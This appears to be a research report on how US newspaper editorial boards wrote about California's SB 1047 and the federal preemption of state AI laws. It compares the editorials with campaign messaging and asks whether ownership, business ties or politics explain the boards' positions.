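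Supporters mainly argued that the bill required very little. Four professors wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders on the same day Lofgren wrote to Wiener. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out that developers would need no license and would assess their own risks, and called the bill "remarkably light-touch" relative to the danger. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, used "light touch" again a week later in a *Fortune* op-ed, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024).

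Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, challenged the bill's opponents more directly. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, disputed the industry's warnings about innovation in a *CalMatters* guest commentary, *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt* (Gandhi, 2024). The week after the eight members wrote to Newsom, Gandhi replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that laws were needed to address both present and future harms. Gandhi added that Congress had still not passed comprehensive laws on data privacy, social media or net neutrality, and that it could override California later.

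Gandhi also accused the members of echoing the industry's talking points. A *San Francisco Chronicle* news report, which Government Technology republished as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, said their arguments "appear to echo" those of Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen.

Some textual evidence supports this. Andreessen Horowitz had cited Meta's decision to withhold AI models from the European Union, and Lofgren used the same example five days later. But she took it from a news article published in July, which anyone following the subject could have read. She also supported the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute. OpenAI, in turn, quoted her warning that developers might leave the state, and NetChoice's coalition quoted the eight members as saying that controlling what users do is impossible.

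### The campaigns over preemption

In 2025 the industry's message became a call for one national standard. That August, OpenAI urged Newsom to help align state rules with national ones, and asked him to imagine winning the Space Race under state-by-state restrictions on transistors. *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late*, from the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, warned against "fifty different rulebooks." A signed article in Lawfare quoted Representative Jay Obernolte's view that AI regulation should be predominantly federal. On 18 November, Trump demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes," as quoted in R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* (2025).

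Two backers of this message, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, also made large donations to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposed Alex Bores in New York. No evidence connects this election spending to any editorial.

Opponents of the 2025 moratorium talked mostly about harms that voters already recognized. Kak and Myers-West, who lead the AI Now Institute, pointed out that two-thirds of states had laws against AI-generated deepfake pornography and half had laws on deceptive election material. More than 30 California legislators from both parties told House leaders that the moratorium threatened public safety, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). In a letter released by Rep. Matsui's office, California members of Congress warned against pausing the states' work for a decade.

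Safety advocates also wanted national rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, the group urged them to pass in Congress the parts of the bill they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protections. A board that calls for federal rules is therefore not necessarily repeating the industry's message.

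### Comparing the texts

Shared phrases can suggest that an editorial board copied a campaign document, but only if the document appeared before the editorial. Common phrases are weaker evidence. "Patchwork" is a poor clue because technology companies have used it against state laws since Californians adopted a privacy law by ballot initiative in 2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*.

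The next step is to compare the people and statistics each text cites. A shared mistake is especially strong evidence of borrowing, because two writers are unlikely to make the same one independently. The comparison can also show which of the campaign's main facts the board left out and whether the board answered the other side.

| | Los Angeles Times, 22 August 2024 | The Seattle Times, by 24 June 2025 | Bloomberg's opening, 4 December 2025 |
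|---|---|---|---|
| Telling phrases | "Important first step"; "light-touch," quoted from the professors; "patchwork" | "Taking a back seat," quoted from Washington's attorney general | "Single rule book"; "50 different US statehouses" |
| People and documents cited | The professors; the eight members of Congress; the 2023 letter asking for a pause | Two senators; 40 attorneys general; two Washington State officials | Goldman Sachs Research |
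| Statistics | More than 1,000 signatories of the pause letter | $1.2 billion for broadband; 214,000 residents | $150 billion invested; $7 trillion in possible output; 600 state bills |
| Closest earlier message | The professors' letter, 15 days before | The attorneys general's letter, over five weeks before | Trump's post, 16 days before |
| Campaign points left out | The $100 million threshold; a poll showing 77% support | Catastrophic risk | Competition with China |
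| The other side's case | Reported at length and partly answered | Absent | Absent |

The *Los Angeles Times* board presented its argument in the same order as Bengio and his fellow professors. The professors wrote that federal rules would exist "in a perfect world," that Congress was gridlocked, and that California had led on green energy and consumer privacy and could lead again. The board wrote that "ideally" the federal government would lead, that Congress had failed to, and that California had led on net neutrality, data privacy and children's online safety.

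The board's examples are closer to Gandhi's than to the professors', and they also resemble those in Wiener's own argument. In its letter asking for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that he had "repeatedly pointed to Congressional inaction" on subjects from social media to data privacy.

But the board also left out much of what a campaign would have wanted. Supporters usually answered the worry about start-ups by saying that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, but the editorial doesn't mention that figure. It also omits a poll Gandhi cited, in which 77% of likely voters backed the bill. The board left the objection about liability unanswered, though the letter it quoted contained a partial reply, that the bill did not make companies strictly liable for a catastrophe. A board working from a campaign's notes would probably have used at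 least one of these points.

Board members most likely read the professors' letter, or news coverage of it, and found it persuasive. TIME had reported the "light-touch" sentence, so the board could have found it without contact with the campaign. This would still be influence, but it was open because the board told readers whom it was quoting.

The board paid less attention to a good reply from the other side. Three days before the editorial, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but that AI differed because the federal interest was so substantial. The board wrote that "AI is no different" from the subjects on which California had already led, without saying why Lofgren and Eshoo were wrong. It may not have seen their letter, which was not addressed to the press.

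*The Seattle Times* editorial on the moratorium matches the safety advocates' messaging poorly, since it does not mention catastrophic risk. Its examples of deepfakes and election advertising do match Kak and Myers-West's, but so many states regulate both that a board almost anywhere could have found such laws in its own state. All three of the Seattle board's examples came from Washington State. The board had also called for action on deepfakes in 2024, before Congress proposed the moratorium, so its concern predated the campaign.

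The editorial most closely matches the messaging of the attorneys general, who were not neutral either. The moratorium would have taken away some of their power to enforce state law, and the board noted that it would undo much of what their offices had done. The board did not treat this as a reason to check their claims against what the moratorium's supporters said. The editorial followed one side's messaging fairly closely, though that side was mainly elected officials defending their own authority.

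Bloomberg's opening resembles Trump's post of 18 November in both structure and wording. Trump claimed that investment in AI had made the American economy the "hottest" in the world, then warned that state regulation threatened this growth (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). The board started with investment and growth forecasts, then asked whether 50 statehouses should be in charge. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's 2024 letter against SB 1047 had a similar structure, with an estimate from the consulting firm McKinsey near the top. However, editorial writers at a financial news company could easily have chosen to start with investment figures without a lobbyist's suggestion.

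*'ONE RULE'* (Bellan, 2025) reported on 8 December that Trump had announced on social media that there must be "only One Rulebook." Bloomberg's editorial had used the phrase "single rule book" four days earlier, so the board was not repeating the president's slogan. There is also no evidence that Trump took the phrase from Bloomberg, since the image is an obvious one for anybody who objects to fifty sets of rules.

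### What the comparison cannot prove

An editorial can resemble a campaign's messaging even if the campaign did not influence the board. The board and a lobbyist may both have read the bill and the same news reports, and there are only so many arguments for or against a state law. The board may also have held its view for years and quoted the campaign because the campaign agreed with it.

A lack of resemblance doesn't prove independence either, because a company's representative could persuade a board in a private meeting and the board could then write the editorial in its own words. Proving influence would take other evidence, such as emails, drafts, a board member's account or a change of position soon after a meeting. No such evidence turned up for any of the three editorials in the table.

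### The Seattle board's interview with Brad Smith

One editorial discloses a conversation with an AI company, an interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. A Texas newspaper reprinted the editorial on 19 February 2025 under the label "Other voices" and credited it to *The Seattle Times*, so the Seattle board conducted the interview.

The interview concerned a blog post that Microsoft executives and venture capitalists had published just before the November 2024 election. The post said that regulation of AI "should be implemented only if its benefits outweigh its costs." The Seattle Times' *The ethical dilemmas of AI need illumination* (2025) reported that Smith, one of the post's authors, had clarified that the benefits should go to the public, not to corporations or the government. When the board asked whether people disagreed about what benefits the public, Smith replied that they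 did, "every day and everywhere."

Smith had a chance to explain his company's test in person and make it sound more public-spirited. But the board did not adopt the test, which almost any law could pass or fail depending on how someone estimates costs and benefits. The board gave more space to a reflection on AI by Pope Francis, which warned that people might lose control of AI systems and that a few might profit while many became poorer. It sided with the pope's call for extensive deliberation.

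Four months later, the same board opposed the moratorium in an editorial that does not mention Microsoft. There is no sign that Smith made the board wary of state regulation, if that was his aim. The conversation is public only because the board mentioned it. Boards often meet companies, officials and advocates without telling readers, so other boards may have had similar meetings about the state bills.

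### From the editorial page to lawmakers

SB 1047's supporters seem to have made little use of the *Los Angeles Times* endorsement as a selling point. The paper's reporters listed the editorial board among the bill's supporters when they covered the veto. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, noted the endorsement in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* but complained that the board had not worried about the bill's details.

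After the veto, the bill's sponsors issued a list of supporters, quoted in *SB 1047 Was Vetoed But Public Commentary Now Can Assist*, that included more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several unions and over 180 artists, but no newspaper. A California State Senate press release supporting the bill cited Bengio's op-ed in *Fortune*. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporters' history of the campaign, highlights endorsements from Elon Musk and the actors' union but none from a newspaper.

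No lawmaker has publicly credited an editorial with changing a vote. The *Los Angeles Times* endorsement of SB 1047 is unlikely to have had a large effect, because it came a week after the bill cleared its last committee. Astral Codex Ten gives the final votes as 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. The bill had eight more votes than it needed in each chamber, so the editorial could have decided the outcome only by winning over at least nine members of one chamber.

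Anthropic's influence on the same bill is much easier to establish. According to Government Technology, Wiener, the bill's sponsor, publicly accepted amendments the company had suggested, including one that dropped a planned new state agency and another that limited when the attorney general could sue.

Newsom then vetoed SB 1047 against the board's advice. Supporters of the bill mostly blamed his ties to the technology industry. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor, as a lobbyist. Astral Codex Ten pointed to the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against the bill. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* also attributed the veto to industry pressure. These accounts come from the losing side,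 and Astral Codex Ten's relies partly on anonymous sources. They show that opponents had access to Newsom, but they don't show that this access caused the veto.

Newsom's veto can be compared with industry messaging in the same way as the editorials. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really held his objection that the bill overlooked small models, but the California Chamber of Commerce had made the same objection to him 23 days before the veto. It wrote that a law based on computing power was both "overly broad and too narrow," because cheaper and more efficient models could still cause critical harm. It also offered to support an executive order or another bill the following year, and Newsom signed a different bill a year later.

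The veto message therefore resembles the Chamber's letter more than it resembles any editorial, but the governor's staff did not simply copy the letter. The Chamber said 35 of the 50 leading AI companies were in California, while Newsom put the number at 32 in his message, Roll Call reported. He could also have reached the objection independently, since it follows from the text of the bill.

There is even less evidence that the editorials on preemption had an effect. The Seattle board asked for more pressure on Senate Republicans, but both of Washington's senators were Democrats, and one of them, Maria Cantwell, was already leading the opposition. The final vote was 99–1, so we also can't tell whether any senator needed persuading by a newspaper.

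Bloomberg's board published its editorial as Congress was dropping the preemption clause from the defense bill, so the editorial did not keep the clause in. It also cannot have prompted Trump's executive order, because a draft of the order had leaked two weeks earlier.

The searches did not cover academic studies of AI editorials or of editorials' influence on state legislation. SB 1047 would suit a study of influence because the state Senate voted on the bill both before and after the *Los Angeles Times* endorsed it. The study could check whether senators from the paper's circulation area changed their votes more often than other senators. However, Wiener amended the bill between the two votes, and Los Angeles senators may have had their own reasons to respond to those changes, such as Hollywood actors' campaign for the bill.

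## Do ownership, business interests or politics explain the positions better?

Politics fits the boards' positions on SB 1047 somewhat better than business interests do, but it does not fit their positions on preemption, where conservative boards disagreed with each other. Ownership may explain why the *Los Angeles Times* seems to have stopped writing editorials on AI laws. No editorial found for this report shows an owner changing a paper's position on an AI law.

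The comparison covers only eight editorials about the state frontier bills or preemption, all from August 2024 to December 2025. Two are known only through other people's articles and letters, and the original publisher of another is uncertain.

| Board | Owner | Known tie to AI companies | Political tradition | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, 2024 | Patrick Soon-Shiong | None known at the time | Liberal | For SB 1047 |
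| Southern California News Group, 2024 | Alden Global Capital | Suing OpenAI and Microsoft | Libertarian | Seems to have leaned against SB 1047 |
| Financial Times, 2024 | Nikkei | Licenses articles to OpenAI | Centrist, pro-market | Wanted SB 1047's rules reworked; preferred federal rules |
| The Seattle Times, 2025 | Mainly the Blethen family | Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund an AI fellowship there | Endorsed Harris in 2024 | Against the moratorium |
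| Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2025 | Block Communications | None known | Endorsed Trump in 2020 | Against the moratorium |
| Bloomberg, 2025 | Michael Bloomberg | Sells AI tools to financial firms | Centrist, pro-business | For a single rule book |
| Washington State board, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | States should lead until Congress acts |
| Denver Gazette, 2025 | Philip Anschutz | None known | Conservative | For Trump's executive order |

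With so few cases, one mistake could change the pattern. If the Southern California News Group's lost editorial did not discuss SB 1047, for example, only two boards would have known views on that bill. The table also can't show cause, because owners choose editors, and a board may share its owner's politics without receiving instructions.

### The *Los Angeles Times* after October 2024

Patrick Soon-Shiong, who made his fortune in pharmaceuticals, had owned the *Los Angeles Times* for six years when its board endorsed SB 1047. There is no sign that he objected. Seven weeks later, on 11 October 2024, he told the board that the paper would not endorse a presidential candidate, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Los Angeles Times editorials editor resigns after owner blocks presidential endorsement* (2024). The board had planned to endorse Kamala Harris. Mariel Garza, the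 editorials editor, resigned on 23 October, and ABC News' *Two more LA Times editorial board members resign* reported that Robert Greene and Karin Klein resigned a day later.

The rest of the board soon left too. Garza's deputy took a job at a water agency, and the environment writer returned to the newsroom in December. That left Carla Hall, who wrote once a week and only about local issues, such as homelessness and rebuilding after the January fires. In February 2025 she announced she would leave at the end of March, saying she did not know what future a "one-woman editorial board" had, according to CJR's *Last Member of LA Times Editorial Board Takes Buyout* (2025).

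House Republicans proposed the moratorium in May, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. Unless Soon-Shiong had hired new editorial writers by then, the Los Angeles Times had no staff to write editorials on either measure. This explains the lack of later editorials better than a change of mind about AI does. The owner's decision still mattered because it led to the departures, but it concerned a presidential election rather than AI.

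Soon-Shiong's politics do not clearly predict a position on AI. CJR noted that by early 2025 he was praising both Elon Musk and Donald Trump on social media. Musk had supported SB 1047, while Trump later demanded an end to differing state laws. Soon-Shiong also needed federal approval for his latest medical products, which gave him a reason to stay on good terms with the administration. That might influence a future board, but no *Los Angeles Times* editorials on AI were found from after the departures, so this could not be tested.

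### *The Washington Post* under Bezos's instruction

Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and owns *The Washington Post*, openly changed its opinion policy in February 2025, announcing that the section would write every day in defense of "personal liberties and free markets," PBS reported. The section would not publish dissenting views on those two subjects, and its editor, David Shipley, resigned, according to Axios' *WashPost opinion editor resigns after Jeff Bezos announces changes to Opinion section* (2025). Soon-Shiong approved of the change, writing "Welcome to the club Jeff!" in a post quoted by CJR.

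Searches found no *Post* editorial on state AI laws from before or after February 2025, so the effect of that instruction on the board's position can't be measured. A board with such an instruction might be expected to oppose SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Critics have found a pattern of undisclosed conflicts of interest in *Washington Post* editorials on other subjects. *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure* (Folkenflik, 2025), published by NPR, reported that several recent editorials did not disclose Bezos's interest in the matters they discussed. *The Washington Post runs three editorials failing to disclose Jeff Bezos’ conflicts* (Kennedy) listed three. The board had praised Trump's planned White House ballroom, to which Amazon was a major donor; supported the military's effort to build nuclear reactors, a technology in which Amazon had invested; and urged officials in Washington,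 D.C., to approve self-driving cars just after Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, announced that it was coming to the city. The *Post* added a disclosure to the ballroom editorial after a journalism professor pointed out the omission.

The self-driving car editorial comes closest to the subject of state AI laws, because in it the board asked a local government to let companies use an AI system. It doesn't show whether the board thought local governments should have the power to decide this.

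In June, Washingtonian (2026) raised the same problem about the *Post*'s support for data centers. A spokesperson replied that editorials mentioning Amazon or Bezos "in a meaningful way" aim to make clear that Bezos owns the paper. That policy doesn't cover editorials that help Amazon without mentioning it. An editorial on federal preemption could easily do so, because Amazon develops its own AI models and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

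It is less clear which side Amazon's interests would favor. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while TechNet, a trade group to which Amazon belongs, opposed it. One could explain a *Post* editorial on either side by pointing to one of Bezos's investments, so the explanation is too flexible to be very useful.

In *Jeff Bezos's Washington Post Is Obsessed With Union-Bashing*, published in *The New Republic*, Noah (2026) wrote that the Post seems to argue unerringly for its owner's financial interests. The examples are real, but critics looking for conflicts of interest will mostly collect editorials that have them. A fair test would also count editorials that went against Amazon's interests. It would need to include subjects on which free-market principles and Amazon's interests conflict, because a sincere free-market board would oppose many of the same regulations as Amazon.

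The only *Post* editorial on AI policy found in full or in part is about such a subject. On 11 December 2025, the day Trump signed his order against state AI laws, the board criticized his decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. It argued that national security was a better reason to block those sales than to tax Canadian car parts, according to the text in iNFOnews' *Editorial Roundup*. A strict free-market position would favor selling the chips, while Amazon, which buys Nvidia's chips in huge numbers, might benefit if fewer went abroad.

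An editorial in the same roundup from *The Wall Street Journal*, which Bezos does not own, also mocked the idea that America could trust Beijing with advanced AI chips. Worry about China is enough to explain both editorials without appealing to ownership.

The Washington Post also published an argument for state regulation after Bezos's instruction. In spring 2025, it ran the outside researchers' op-ed against the moratorium, in which they argued that state AI laws play a key role in protecting consumers. The op-ed appeared before Shipley's permanent successor, Adam O'Neal, took over that summer, so it is weak evidence of how editors applied the policy later.

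### Other owners

Michael Bloomberg donated in support of Micah Lasher, who defeated Alex Bores. Lasher had worked for him while Bloomberg was mayor, which is a simpler explanation for the donation than a link to the editorial that Bloomberg's board had published six months before the primary.

Philip Anschutz owns both the *Denver Gazette*, which welcomed Trump's order, and the *Washington Examiner*, which ran the July 2025 article regretting the end of the moratorium. Their agreement may reflect his influence, but the *Examiner* article does not appear to be an editorial. Both outlets are conservative, so the agreement could also come from the politics of the staff he employs.

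### Lawsuits and licenses

Newspapers have a financial stake in AI because developers trained their models partly on news articles. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Eight papers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital, including *The Orange County Register*, *The Mercury News*, the *Chicago Tribune* and New York's *Daily News*, sued the same companies in April 2024. Other publishers sold OpenAI access to their articles. The *Financial Times* and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, signed deals in spring 2024. Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle* and the Albany *Times Union*, followed that October, and *The Washington Post* did so in April 2025.

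In spring 2025 a federal judge allowed the main copyright claims by the *Times* and the Alden papers to proceed. The searches did not show where the lawsuits and licenses stood in late 2026, so this comparison uses their status when each editorial appeared.

If business interests decided editorials, publishers suing OpenAI should have supported tough state laws, and those with licensing deals should have sided with the company. The Southern California News Group is the best test because its business interests conflicted with its politics. Its largest paper, the *Register*, was suing OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, yet the group's board also seems to have leaned against the bill. The evidence is thin, but it favors politics over business as the explanation.

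The *Financial Times* fits the business explanation better. Like OpenAI, it preferred federal rules to California's, and it had signed a licensing deal with OpenAI about five months before the editorial. But the *Los Angeles Times* board also preferred federal rules in principle, and the paper had no known deal with an AI company at the time. The *Financial Times* board also wanted lawmakers to rework the rules, which was more than OpenAI had asked of California.

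*The Seattle Times* doesn't fit the business-interest explanation. In October 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI helped pay for a program that placed AI specialists at several newspapers, including the *Times*. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect companies from differing state laws, but the paper's editorial board opposed the moratorium that June.

Sorting publishers by whether they sued AI companies or licensed content to them is also too crude, because some did both. News Corp subsidiaries sued the AI search company Perplexity five months after News Corp made its deal with OpenAI, and *The New York Times* licensed articles to Amazon while still suing OpenAI. A board can also favor working with the technology industry while its paper is suing an AI company. In December 2025 the *Times* board urged the Pentagon to work more closely with Silicon Valley, in an editorial that iNFOnews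 reprinted. The board described AI-driven targeting as part of the future of war but warned that companies don't always act in the national interest.

The size of News Corp's deal with OpenAI is another reason to doubt that business interests explain the positions. The deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or roughly $50 million a year, which is about half a percent of the company's revenue. Nothing suggests that OpenAI could cancel it over an unfriendly editorial. The frontier bills also don't deal with copyright, so they would not have changed the value of a license or a lawsuit.

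Publishers had a stronger financial reason to oppose a broad federal moratorium on state AI laws than to support SB 1047. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models, including whether it contains copyrighted material. That information could help a publisher decide whether to sue, and the moratorium could have blocked the requirement. The Pittsburgh board came closest to showing such a motive, since it complained about AI companies using writers' work without payment in the same editorial in which it opposed the moratorium.

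### The Alden papers' copyright editorials

Many Alden papers ran editorials in March 2025 attacking proposals by OpenAI and Google that the White House protect their ability to train models on copyrighted work. These editorials show that a chain can use its opinion pages to defend its business.

OpenAI made its copyright request and asked for relief from state AI laws in the same document. The papers could have attacked both requests, but no evidence was found that they discussed the one about state laws. Their interest in copyright explains their editorials on copyright, but those editorials do not show support for SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

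Papers with the same owner can also differ politically. Alden owns both *The Mercury News* and the *Register*, and both are suing OpenAI, but *The Mercury News* has generally had a more liberal editorial page. A disagreement between their boards over SB 1047 would have been good evidence that politics matters more than ownership and business interests. Hearst's *Chronicle* and *Times Union* could have provided a similar test. But *The Mercury News*, the *Chronicle* and the *Times Union* have no known editorials on the state bills.

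### Political traditions

Greenhut offered a political explanation, writing that many of the outlets dismayed by Newsom's veto had "an almost magical faith in government intervention." Political tradition fits the two California boards' positions on SB 1047. The liberal *Los Angeles Times* supported the bill, and the Southern California News Group, whose *Register* has been libertarian for generations, seems to have disliked it. Greenhut's newspaper columns have identified him as a member of the group's editorial board. That makes him better informed about its views than an outside columnist, but also more likely to present his own opinion as the board's.

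*The Wall Street Journal* has a similar free-market tradition, and what little is known of its recent position fits that tradition. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest on the site Newsroom America, reported on 20 September that the *Journal*'s board was skeptical of AI executives' calls for a slowdown and thought their warnings might be self-interested. The board accepted that there was reason for caution but warned that regulatory overreaction has downsides too. *Media Monitor* (2026) of 2 October reported that the board thought Trump had the right instincts on AI because he understood the danger of letting Chinese models dominate.

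These are second-hand summaries, and the September one seems to describe the *Journal*'s opinion newsletter, so neither establishes the board's position on a state law. But they count against the idea that News Corp's license made the board deferential to OpenAI, because a board protecting that relationship would have had little reason to question AI executives' motives.

A free-market tradition still does not reliably predict a board's view of a particular bill. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published both a defense of the moratorium and an argument for mandated transparency. A *Journal* editorial welcoming SB 53 would be surprising but would not contradict the paper's principles.

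Political leanings explain even less about preemption. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* endorsed Trump in 2020, yet its board opposed a moratorium in his tax bill. *The Seattle Times*, which endorsed Harris in 2024, opposed it too. The conservative *Denver Gazette* supported Trump's order. The editorial board of Bloomberg, whose owner sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, wanted a single set of national rules.

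Officials also crossed party lines, both in the attorneys general's letters against a moratorium and in state requirements for AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Republican-led Utah had joined Democratic-led Connecticut and Washington in requiring developers to embed data that lets people check whether AI created or altered an image. Some other Republican-led states held back.

The split among conservative boards makes sense because preemption gives those who want less regulation a reason to support it and those who distrust Washington a reason to oppose it. The *Gazette* favored letting Washington block the states to reduce regulation, while the Pittsburgh board defended the states' freedom to experiment. Liberal boards face a similar choice because they may want rules that are both strict and nationwide.
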